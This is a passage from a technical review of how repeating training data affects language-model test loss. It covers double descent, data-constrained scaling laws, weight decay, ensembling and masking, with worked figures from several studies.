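The approximation is rough in the first row, because 50 examples in 100 dimensions aren't close to being at right angles to each other. The total is highest near $r = n/m = 90$, where it is close to the 3.1% median in the language models. This is probably a coincidence, because the total is a squared error and the median comes from log probabilities.

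The regression explains how copies can do more harm than their share of the data suggests, without invoking attention heads or a shortage of space. But it puts the peak in the wrong place. In the approximation, quadrupling the data quadruples the worst repeat count, whereas in the language models a sixteenfold change in data hardly moved it. And if $m$ is the number of parameters, $n/m$ is the same for every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the worst count should be the same too, but it fell by a factor of nine across these models.

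Chudnovsky and colleagues note that the regression's peak depends only weakly on $n$, and connect this with the small effect of training length in the language models. But they are comparing different quantities. The number of distinct repeated examples at the peak stays constant in the approximation, at about $m/9$ when repeats make up a tenth of the rows, whereas in the language models the repeat count stays constant and the size of the pool changes.

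This may be because least squares solves for the best fit directly, while a language model needs many passes to memorize a document. If larger models need fewer passes, the worst repeat count could depend on model size and hardly at all on the amount of data. The training loss on the repeated documents could test this, but the study reports only the final test losses.

### Does the pool fill the model's capacity?

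The new peak also counts against the suggestion by Hernandez and colleagues that the damage is worst when memorizing the pool takes up much of the model's capacity. The pool that damages the largest model most has 4.5 million tokens, which contain about 19 million bits at 2.93 nats (4.2 bits) per token. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives this model a capacity of 1.24 billion bits, so the pool takes up about 1.5% of it.

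Less generous assumptions raise the figure without changing the conclusion. If only the parameters outside the vocabulary tables can store text, the share is 3%. With the lowest capacity estimate, 0.78 bits per parameter, it is 7%. The capacity estimates come from models that had nothing else to learn, so a model also learning from 6 billion tokens of fresh text may have much less room. But this pool would fill the remaining room only if the model had lost nearly all of its capacity.

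The worst pool also doesn't fill a constant share of model capacity. For the smallest model, it has about 350,000 bits, or 0.3% of capacity. A stronger objection is that a limit on storage space would not shift so much with training length. For a given model size, the worst pool was about 16 times larger on the longest budget than on the shortest.

If the model has capacity to spare, the harm must come from how it memorizes. In the regression, fitting a repeated example shifts the coefficients by an amount that reflects that example's error, and the shift affects predictions for every new input that overlaps with the example. Something similar could happen in a language model if memorizing a document changes weights the model also uses for other text. This would be consistent with the damage to copying in the 2022 models, but neither study measured this interference directly.

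### Is the repetition peak double descent?

Hernandez and colleagues call the peak double descent. Chudnovsky and colleagues describe their loss curves only as non-monotonic and mention double descent as related theory. Whether the peak counts as double descent depends on whether the term refers to the shape of the loss curve or to its cause.

The repetition peak isn't double descent in the strict sense used by Nakkiran and colleagues. As in the 2022 runs, the variable is the repeat count, not model size, training time or amount of data, and the curve rises at first instead of falling. The models were also far too small to memorize their whole training set, so the peak can't be the point where they first fit all of it.

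The regression's peak is finite and comes from shared errors. The regression also lacks the usual cause of double descent, a direction in which the data barely vary, because it always has more unique examples than coefficients and extra copies only strengthen directions that the data already cover. In the approximation, adding more copies of a fixed set of repeated examples never brings the error back down, so this mechanism can't produce a second descent during training.

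The case for calling it double descent is stronger if we look only at the repeated pool. The pool grows from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of millions as we read the curve from right to left. The model goes from fitting the pool easily to hardly fitting it at all, and the test loss peaks in between. In the 2022 runs with 122 repeats, the damage began at about the model size where the training loss on the pool approached zero. Even the regression has a soft version of this threshold, since at $rm = n$ the fit has absorbed half of each repeated example's error. But the number of passes changes with the pool's size, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of adding data.

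Under the strict definition, the peak at a repeated fraction of 10% isn't double descent, although it is probably related to the pool's own interpolation threshold. The 2022 runs with 90% repeated tokens do count as epoch-wise double descent.

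## Training for many epochs on the whole corpus

When every document repeats, the model gets no new text to help it recover from what it memorizes. If developers run short of suitable text, for example in mathematics or in a language with few speakers, they can stop after one pass or train on the same text again. Repeating the whole corpus is also the simplest setting in which to look for double descent, because only training time changes.

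### The four-epoch result and the 200-epoch bump

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly on subsets of a web collection called C4. They found that repeating the data for a few epochs did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. On 19 language tasks, models trained for up to four epochs did about as well as those trained for one. With 44 epochs, the loss started to rise partway through training.

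To describe the declining value of repeats, they assumed that each pass over a token is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives, approximately, an effective amount of data

$$D' = U + U k\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/k}\right),$$

which replaces $D$ in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their fit gave $k \approx 15.4$.

| Epochs | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
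|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Muennighoff and colleagues report in an appendix that when they trained several models on 100 million tokens, the test loss of every model rose at 200 epochs and then fell again with more training. They call this epoch-wise double descent. The graph in the journal version, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), shows models with 14, 44 and 83 million parameters trained for up to 9,000 epochs.

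The evidence is limited, though. Each point on the graph is a separate model at the end of its own run, so the graph doesn't show a single model getting worse and then recovering during training. The marked epoch counts jump from 140 to 200 and then to 910, which leaves the position and height of any peak uncertain.

The model sizes are a bigger problem. The lowest loss the team reached on this corpus was 3.72 nats (5.4 bits) per token, so 100 million tokens contain about 540 million bits. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the three models could store about 9%, 29% and 55% of that. On the usual account, a model too small to fit its data shouldn't have a peak, so an interpolation threshold doesn't easily explain the smallest model's bump. All three models got worse at the same epoch count, so the cause could also be something in how the team set up the 200-epoch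 runs.

The effective-data formula can't represent a rising loss, so Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs whose loss rose out of the fit, along with others in which extra epochs or parameters did harm. Their main fit used 182 runs, and a variant that allowed for such harm used 296. They argue that predicting the rise isn't very useful, since a developer can stop training. That is reasonable for planning a run, but the fitted curve is no evidence against double descent because these runs were excluded.

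### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated data directly, rather than inferring it from a formula fitted to all their runs. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on the Common Crawl part of SlimPajama, a deduplicated text collection. The 175 runs used 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, split into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. None used weight decay or dropout.

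Each repeated run had two single-epoch baselines. Comparing it with a run on the same $U$ tokens shows whether the extra epochs helped. Comparing it with a run on $D$ fresh tokens, which uses the same compute, shows how much the lack of new text hurt performance.

To put a value on repeats, Chai and Xiong looked up how many fresh tokens, $U_{\text{eq}}$, would have given the repeated run's loss in one epoch. The value of a repeated token is then

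$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}.$$

$\eta$ is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they add nothing. A 59-million-parameter model trained twice on the same 25 billion tokens did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so $\eta = 0.85$. But the loss curve is so flat at that point that an error of 0.002 bits per byte would put $\eta$ anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

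In the main runs, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth about 0.65 fresh tokens on average at 300 training tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 training tokens per parameter. A negative value means that stopping after one epoch would have produced a better model.

The cost is the difference in loss from the run on fresh text with equal compute. It closely followed

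$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\, z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U},$$

where $N$ includes the vocabulary table. In words, $z$ is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters, trained for four epochs. The table converts the cost to nats at 4.2 bytes per token.

| | 10 billion unique tokens | 1 billion unique tokens |
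|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per parameter | 40 | 4 |
| $z$ | 0.3 | 3 |
| Excess loss (bits per byte) | 0.006 | 0.066 |
| Excess loss (nats per token) | 0.016 | 0.19 |

With a tenth of the text, repeating the data for the same four epochs raised the loss by about 12 times as much. This larger increase is close to the 0.2 nats that Hernandez and colleagues estimated for halving the size of an 800-million-parameter model.

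Both cases lie outside the range of sizes on which the formula is based, and a separate experiment by Chai and Xiong suggests that it overstates the penalty for repetition in the second. Their model with about 1 billion parameters reached 0.979 bits per byte after four epochs over 1 billion tokens and 0.955 after one epoch over 4 billion fresh tokens. The difference of 0.024 is about a third of what the formula predicts. The formula was roughly right for a 59-million-parameter model in the same series, so the penalty seems to grow more slowly with model size than the formula implies.

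Repeating the text was still much better than stopping after one epoch over the 1 billion tokens, when the larger model's loss was 1.070. The next three epochs lowered it by 0.09.

Chai and Xiong also define a critical epoch count, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}.$$

Here $N$ excludes the vocabulary table. With 10 billion unique tokens, $R_c$ is about 6.5, so four epochs are well within it. With 1 billion, $R_c$ is about 3.8, although the measured value of the repeats after four epochs was 0.59, still above half. $R_c$ rises to about 10 at 300 tokens per parameter because more unique text per parameter reduces the harm from repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text.

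When Chai and Xiong used their fits to find the best use of a fixed corpus, the loss stopped improving near $R_c$, though it does not necessarily start to rise there. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs.

Besides token counts, the order of repetition and the type of text affect the loss. Repeating each part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with making full passes. After 16 epochs over 200 million tokens, a 59-million-parameter model trained on code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest loss, while one trained on books hadn't begun to get worse. Code is more predictable, so there may be less to memorize, and a model may fit it closely in fewer passes.

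### Why model size matters in some experiments and hardly in others

Some researchers report that larger models tolerate fewer epochs, and others find that size makes little difference. The definition of $z$ explains much of the disagreement. Doubling the model's size doubles $z$ at any given number of epochs if the corpus stays the same, but hardly changes $z$ if the corpus grows in proportion to the model.

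Chai and Xiong ran both kinds of experiment. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) report another fixed-corpus experiment in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens of FineWeb.

| Experiment | Unique text | Parameters | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, web text | 1 billion tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | 15.3 falling to 3.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, web text | 100 million tokens | 11 to 680 million | 21 falling to 6 |
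| Chai and Xiong, web text | 2.5 tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| Chai and Xiong, code | 2.5 tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | 3.1 falling to 2.5 |

On 1 billion tokens, the smallest model in the first row has about 8 unique tokens per parameter and the largest has 0.5. In the experiments by Li, Gu and colleagues on valuable sources, the effect of model size also depended on whether the data grew with the model. A developer who finds the best number of epochs in a small trial can therefore use it for a larger model only if the amount of unique text grows too.

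The ratio of text to parameters doesn't explain every result, though. For their fixed corpus, Chai and Xiong summarize the best number of epochs as $4.5\,(U/N)^{0.51}$, which implies that with ten times as much text, the best number of epochs would be about three times as high. But when Yang and colleagues increased the corpus of an 85-million-parameter model from 10 to 100 million tokens, the best number fell from about 14 to 9.

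The difference may come from how each team trained its models. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and looked for the lowest point within each run. One pass over their smallest corpus took only 76 updates, so the model may have needed several passes to learn the basics. Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate at the end.

The best number of epochs also differs greatly between teams. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 146-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of C4 and got the lowest final loss at 59 epochs, with or without extra deduplication. Chai and Xiong's formula would put the minimum for a model of that size at about four epochs. The safe number of epochs therefore depends on the training settings as well as the amount of text.

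### Laws in which repetition can raise the loss

An effective-data law treats a repeated run as a single epoch over between $U$ and $D$ fresh tokens, so even if the repeats add nothing, the predicted loss can't be higher than it was after the first epoch. In Muennighoff and colleagues' version, $D'$ increases with every pass, so the predicted loss always falls.

Real runs break this limit. Chai and Xiong trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, and its loss was 1.054 bits per byte after one epoch, 0.964 after four and 1.550 after 32. Of the 80 repeated runs in their main set that they could compare with a single epoch over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss.

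Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, remove the limit by adding a penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,\frac{(R-1)N}{U}.$$

The first three terms are Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which every repeated token counts as a new one. The last term is a constant $P$ multiplied by $z$. A repeated token therefore improves the model as much as a new one would, but it also adds to the overfitting.

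With this one extra constant, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law. A version with four constants explained 99%. In that version, the penalty grows as about the 1.7th power of the number of extra epochs, so each further pass adds a larger penalty than the last.

The simple law also gives the number of epochs at which the loss is lowest. For a fixed model and corpus, the loss stops falling when the gain from another pass equals its penalty, which happens at

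$$R_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{\beta B\, U^{1-\beta}}{P N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The fitted values are $B = 4{,}964$, $\beta = 0.427$ and $P = 0.023$ nats. With these values, the law predicts that the minimum on 1 billion tokens comes at about 26 epochs for 127 million parameters, 6 for 1 billion and 4 for 2 billion. Chai and Xiong measured 15, 4 and 4, so the law captures the trend, but its prediction for the smallest model is much too high.

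When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same law to the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, they got a $P$ of 0.0029, about an eighth of the value for their own runs. This difference is probably related to the large difference between teams in the best number of epochs. Training settings can greatly affect $P$, and strong weight decay alone reduced it by about 70%.

Adding the penalty also changes the advice on how to use more compute on a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than model size. Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond a certain amount of compute, training a larger model for fewer epochs works better. They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ operations. Using the effective-data law, they chose 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Using their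 own law, they chose 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave 17.7.

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the basic constants used in the earlier fit. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these constants, $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, and they explained only 71% of the variation among the new single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the new runs, the figure rose to 99% and the effective-data law also favoured larger models.

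*Practical Scaling Laws* adds a different penalty, $cN^{\gamma}/U^{\delta}$, inside a formula that keeps the predicted loss below that of an untrained model. The penalty doesn't depend on the number of epochs because the law predicts the lowest loss reached during a run. The law can therefore describe a model too large for its corpus, but not a loss that rises as training continues.

### Looking for a second fall

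A loss that falls and then keeps rising is U-shaped and doesn't show double descent. The law proposed by Lovelace and colleagues can't produce a second fall, because each new epoch brings a smaller benefit than the last, while the penalty it adds stays the same or grows. Once the penalty exceeds the benefit, the loss keeps rising. They acknowledge that the law doesn't cover double descent. Its close fit is evidence against a second fall only within the 16 epochs they tested.

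The next table lists the longest runs in each study.

| Experiment | Longest runs | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | 16 epochs | Rose in heavily repeated runs |
| Chai and Xiong, 127 million to 2 billion parameters | 32 epochs over 1 billion tokens | Fell, then rose |
| Chai and Xiong, 14 to 59 million parameters | 64 epochs over 1 billion tokens | No clear rise |
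| Yang and colleagues, 11 to 680 million parameters | 40 epochs over 100 million tokens | Fell, then rose |
| Yang and colleagues, 85 million parameters | About 100 epochs over 10 million tokens | Fell, then rose |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 14 to 83 million parameters | 9,000 epochs over 100 million tokens | Rose at 200 epochs, then fell |

Only the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues went past 200 epochs, so the others couldn't have reproduced the bump. The others do show that the loss can keep rising long after its minimum. On 10 million tokens, for example, Yang and colleagues' model reached its lowest loss after about 14 epochs, and its loss had not come back down by about epoch 100.

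Those experiments also covered models on both sides of the likely interpolation threshold. At a loss of about 3.9 nats (5.6 bits) per token, 100 million tokens contain 560 million bits. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a model with about 156 million parameters could store that much. Yang and colleagues trained models with 11 to 680 million parameters on that corpus, and the lowest loss in each run generally fell as the models grew. But using the lowest loss in each run can hide a peak in loss as model size increases. Comparing the losses after all 40 epochs would be a better test.

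Yang and colleagues also analysed a simplified regression model trained repeatedly on the same examples. When the number of parameters equals the number of examples, part of its expected test error grows as the square root of training time, even without random noise in the targets. The cause is probably the same as in ordinary least squares, since the directions in which the data barely vary also take the longest to fit. This explains why the loss keeps rising near the threshold, but not why it would fall again.

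*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson, 2021) offers an explanation for the second fall in test error. In its mathematical model, some useful features of the data are slow to learn. The test error falls as the model learns the quick features, rises as it fits noise, and falls again as it learns the slow ones. Deep networks behaved similarly in experiments. Double descent requires a certain amount of noise, and above a second, higher noise level, early stopping still works well.

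A language model's test loss could plausibly fall a second time, because text contains a lot of unpredictable detail and rare patterns that may be slow to learn. But after dozens of passes over a corpus, a model can lower its training loss by memorizing examples of a rare pattern without learning the pattern. The same runs would have to continue for hundreds of epochs to show which effect is stronger.

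Experiments with diffusion language models also leave open whether loss falls a second time. These models learn to fill in randomly masked words, so each pass over a document presents a different problem, and they can benefit from many more epochs than standard language models. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 21,345 runs to fit a law for the loss of such models. They estimate that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same 1 trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise. However, they assumed a U-shaped loss curve, so the fit would hide a second fall in individual runs.

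Brief rises in validation loss are weaker evidence of double descent. Muennighoff and colleagues saw small spikes when some of their 8.7-billion-parameter models began a new epoch, but the loss then continued to fall. They think the small amount of text used to measure the loss contributed to the spikes. They also suggest that the Galactica team could have improved its model by training past the start of the fifth epoch. Some of what that team described as double descent may have been similar temporary spikes.

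A second fall in loss, even if real, would help a developer only if it took the loss below the first minimum. The 146-million-parameter model did best at 59 epochs, and training it to 200 epochs just to reach the bump would have used more than three times as much compute.

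## Regularization, ensembles and other ways to reduce the damage

A developer can avoid the rise in test loss by stopping training when the loss reaches its minimum, but how low that minimum is depends on how the model trains. Weight decay and ensembling, two old statistical techniques, can lower it. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, and ensembling averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

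### How a penalty and an average reduce variance

In least squares, the error peaks because the fit divides the noise in the targets by very small singular values. Ridge regularization adds a penalty, $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, to the squared error that the fit minimizes. Along a direction with singular value $s$, the expected error from noise changes from

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{(s^2+\lambda)^2}.$$

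The first expression grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. The second never exceeds $\sigma^2/4\lambda$ and approaches zero as $s$ does, because the penalty holds the coefficient near zero where the data give little information about it. The penalty also introduces bias, because it shrinks the estimates of the true coefficients.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the inputs vary equally in every direction, the best penalty is $\lambda = d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, regardless of the number of data points. For the earlier regression with 1,000 coefficients, this gives $\lambda = 10$. The table shows the excess test error with and without this penalty, approximated for large $d$.

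| Data points | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | diverges | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The ridge penalty removes the peak completely and makes almost no difference far from the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that with the best penalty, an extra data point never raises the expected error. With that penalty, each direction contributes $\sigma^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ to the error, where $s$ is the direction's singular value, and adding a data point can't lower any singular value. They also found a counterexample, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that depends on the input, in which the error still rises with more data even under the best ridge penalty. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for transformers.

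Averaging works differently. Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be one model's expected squared error and $C_{\text{cross}}$ the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. As Yang and colleagues write it, the average of $K$ models has an expected error of

$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{K}.$$

If $C_{\text{self}} = 1$ and $C_{\text{cross}} = 0.6$, averaging four models gives an error of 0.7, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.6. Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. In plain least squares, every run that starts from zero ends at the same solution, so averaging repeated runs would not lower the peak. Neural networks start from random weights and see the data in a random order, so their errors differ and averaging can reduce them.

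### Weight decay

Language-model developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that this is far too low for repeated text. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, assuming that text was scarce but compute was plentiful. With a decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter one, even though they had tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each. Once they also tuned the decay, every increase in size lowered the loss.

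| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best loss with the usual weight decay was about 3.75 nats per token. With tuned weight decay, the fitted loss curve levels off at 3.43 as models grow. The usual recipe would need about 2.1 times as much text to match the tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model.

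The tuning has to be redone for each model size if the corpus stays the same. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 throughout, loss no longer fell steadily with size. But when the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best decay stayed at around 0.8 and the best number of epochs at around 16. Comparing runs partway through can also favour the wrong setting, because with heavy decay the loss falls slowly for most of the run and then drops quickly near the end.

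The team connects its smooth curve with the regression theory, in which a tuned penalty removes double descent. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that there was a peak to remove. The loss under the usual decay rises only at the largest size, and the team didn't train a larger model to see whether it would fall again. The largest model also has fewer layers than the next largest, which the team mentions as another possible reason for its poor result. Choosing the best number of epochs for each model is also a form of early stopping, which tends to hide peaks.

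Lovelace and colleagues measured both the benefit and the drawback of weight decay by fitting the loss floor and the coefficient $P$ of their overfitting penalty for each of four decay values.

| Weight decay | $P$ (nats) | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 gives the 70% cut in $P$ mentioned earlier, but it also raises the loss floor by 0.2 nats. Which effect is larger depends on how many times the data are repeated. For a model with 500 million parameters and 400 million unique tokens, the simplest version of the law gives a loss after four epochs of 3.04 with a decay of 0.1 and 3.05 with a decay of 1.0. After 16 epochs, the losses are 3.12 and 2.96.

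New runs were consistent with this. With 250 million unique tokens and $10^{19}$ operations, the optimum under the law is 3 billion parameters and 2 epochs for the usual decay, and 1 billion parameters and 6 epochs for the stronger one. The model with the usual decay reached a perplexity of 23.1, and the one with the stronger decay reached 20.3. With more text or less compute, the advantage of the stronger decay shrank or disappeared. Switching the corpus to an educational subset of FineWeb changed $P$ by only 5%, so the training settings matter far more here than the choice between these two corpora.

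The decay values from the two studies aren't interchangeable. In AdamW, which both teams used, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. Allowing for batch size, a decay of 1.0 in Lovelace and colleagues' runs removes about 0.3% of a weight per million tokens at the peak learning rate. In Kim and colleagues' tuned 300-million-parameter model, the figure is about 1.8%. A developer who copies a decay value without the learning rate and batch size could get a very different amount of regularization.

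### Ensembles

Kim and colleagues also trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, with different random starting weights and data orders, and averaged their logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities). An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

The best ensembles were made of models that were worse individually. Their members trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so they overfitted more. One member alone had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but eight together reached 3.32. The formula for averages predicts this result well, even though it is for squared error. The team estimates that infinitely many members would reach 3.27, so averaging can remove 0.44 nats of a single member's loss. With eight members, an eighth of that should remain, for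 a loss of about 3.33.

The team's best measured ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, 5.17 times, which is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size. That estimate comes from a curve fitted to the limits of other fitted curves, so I would rely on the measured figure.

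An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but a single model can keep most of the benefit. The eight models generated text, and a new 300-million-parameter model was trained on nine parts of it to one part real text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even a single teacher helped. A model with a loss of 3.71 generated text for a second model of the same size, which reached 3.44 when half its training text was real, but only 4.07 when all of it was generated. The best weight decay for these student models was the usual 0.1, perhaps because so much of their training text was new.

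#### Late overfitting and when to stop

If averaging removes part of the overfitting, each member can train for longer. Yang and colleagues calculated how much longer in a simplified regression model with random features, trained on the same batches in the same order every epoch. They first derived equations for the average training and test loss at every step. They proved that, for Gaussian data, a fixed number of steps and a small enough learning rate, these equations become more accurate as the model gets wider and the batches larger.

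The stopping rules are for the narrower case described earlier, at the interpolation threshold and without noise in the targets, where a single model's error eventually grows as the square root of the training time $\tau$. The error that the models share approaches a constant instead. Suppose that the shared error is still falling towards its limit as $A/\tau$ and the rest is $B\sqrt{\tau}$. The part of the ensemble's error that depends on time is

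$$\frac{A}{\tau} + \frac{B\sqrt{\tau}}{K}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \tau = \left(\frac{2AK}{B}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Yang and colleagues proved that the best training time for large ensembles grows in proportion to $K^{2/3}$, where $K$ is the number of members, if the target depends equally strongly on every feature. With eight times as many members, each should therefore train four times as long. Their less rigorous calculations suggest that the best time grows in proportion to $K$ if the target depends mostly on the features that vary most, and stops growing if it depends more on those that vary least.

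The same analysis covers how to use more compute on a fixed dataset. Under the two-thirds rule, someone with 32 times the compute should train eight times as many models, each for four times as long. In all three cases, the number of models should grow at least as fast as the training time.

Away from the threshold, the square-root growth eventually stops. The evidence from language models is separate and less precise. On 100 million tokens of FineWeb, averaging reduced the late rise in loss and moved the minimum to a later epoch. Four models together also had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide with the same training compute. Kim and colleagues' best ensembles used twice as many epochs, which is consistent with these results but doesn't test the exponent.

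### Masked inputs and diffusion models

Changing the text slightly on each pass could also make it harder to memorize. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) processed each batch twice, once unchanged and once with a random share of the input tokens replaced by a blank marker. The model had to predict the next token both times. After training, the model works like any other language model.

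The team added masking to models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that already had strong, tuned weight decay. On 100 million unique tokens, masking lowered the loss in all five paired runs at every size. The average reduction rose from 0.006 nats for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. On code, the reductions ranged from 0.008 to 0.020. The team estimates that, on corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

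Masking adds compute because it requires a second pass through the model for every batch. The comparison is still reasonable for someone short of text, since the team had already chosen the best training length for the unmasked models. The most striking benchmark result, a 10-point gain on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, is weaker than it looks because the score rose from 45% to 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

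Earlier studies found that diffusion language models, which also train on masked text, made better use of repeated data than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues tested whether the ordinary models did worse only because they had too little weight decay. The table gives the losses they reported for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
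|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's large advantage disappeared. The two kinds of model also had comparable losses at 140 and 664 million parameters. The comparison is inexact. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, which can make those models look worse than they are. But they are also the best values from any epoch, which favors them over the ordinary models, whose figures come from the end of training.

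So the earlier comparisons mostly measured how badly an under-regularized ordinary model overfits. Diffusion models may still be trainable for many more epochs before their loss rises, as Ni and colleagues estimated. But that doesn't by itself make them better models, and they weren't better at this scale.

### The order and concentration of repeats

Arranging the repeats well requires no extra compute. In Chai and Xiong's runs on 1 billion tokens with models of 59 to 511 million parameters, repeating blocks of text in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, as mentioned earlier. Shuffling the blocks within each full pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

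The runs that repeated blocks in a row also had almost no gap between their loss on training text and their loss on new text, so a developer who watched only the gap would have picked the worst arrangement. A small gap normally suggests that a model has memorized little, but here the model had probably memorized each block during its repeats and then forgotten it while training on the next ones, which would leave it with a high loss on both training text and new text.

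Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents did far less harm. Chai and Xiong compared two mixtures for a 45-million-parameter model:

- half of the training tokens came from a pool seen twice;
- a third of them came from a smaller pool seen four times.

Both mixtures had the same number of unique tokens and repeats, and the second mixture's loss was only 0.004 bits per byte higher. These repeat counts are low, though. The experiments on small repeated pools found much more damage at higher counts, and the damage peaked at intermediate counts.

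A related trick is to split words into different tokens on each pass, so the model sees the same text in a slightly different form. In Chai and Xiong's runs, this made results worse when there was little repetition and much better when there was a lot.

| Epochs | Change in loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

These runs did not use strong weight decay. It removed the advantage of diffusion models in other runs, so it might also remove much of the gain at 16 epochs. The result on consecutive blocks seems more likely to hold, because forgetting earlier text is a different problem from overfitting.

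### Tasks where repetition helps

So far, repeated text has been a substitute for fresh text, and usually a worse one. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, no mixture of repeated and fresh text did better than entirely fresh text on any of three sources. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, François Charton and Julia Kempe found that repetition could do better than fresh examples on mathematics problems, even though a computer can generate unlimited fresh ones.

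In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. The score is how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the model gets right. The table shows the average score after about a billion training examples.

| Distinct examples | Divisors correct |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 |
| 25 million | 62 |
| 50 million | 60 |
| 100 million | 37 |
| Always new | 27 |

Too much repetition still caused overfitting, and test loss rose during training for the models trained on 1 million distinct examples. The best repeat count was about 40. With 600 million training examples in total, 7 of the 25 models that repeated 50 million distinct examples learned multiplication modulo 67 almost perfectly, while none of the 30 that always saw new examples did.

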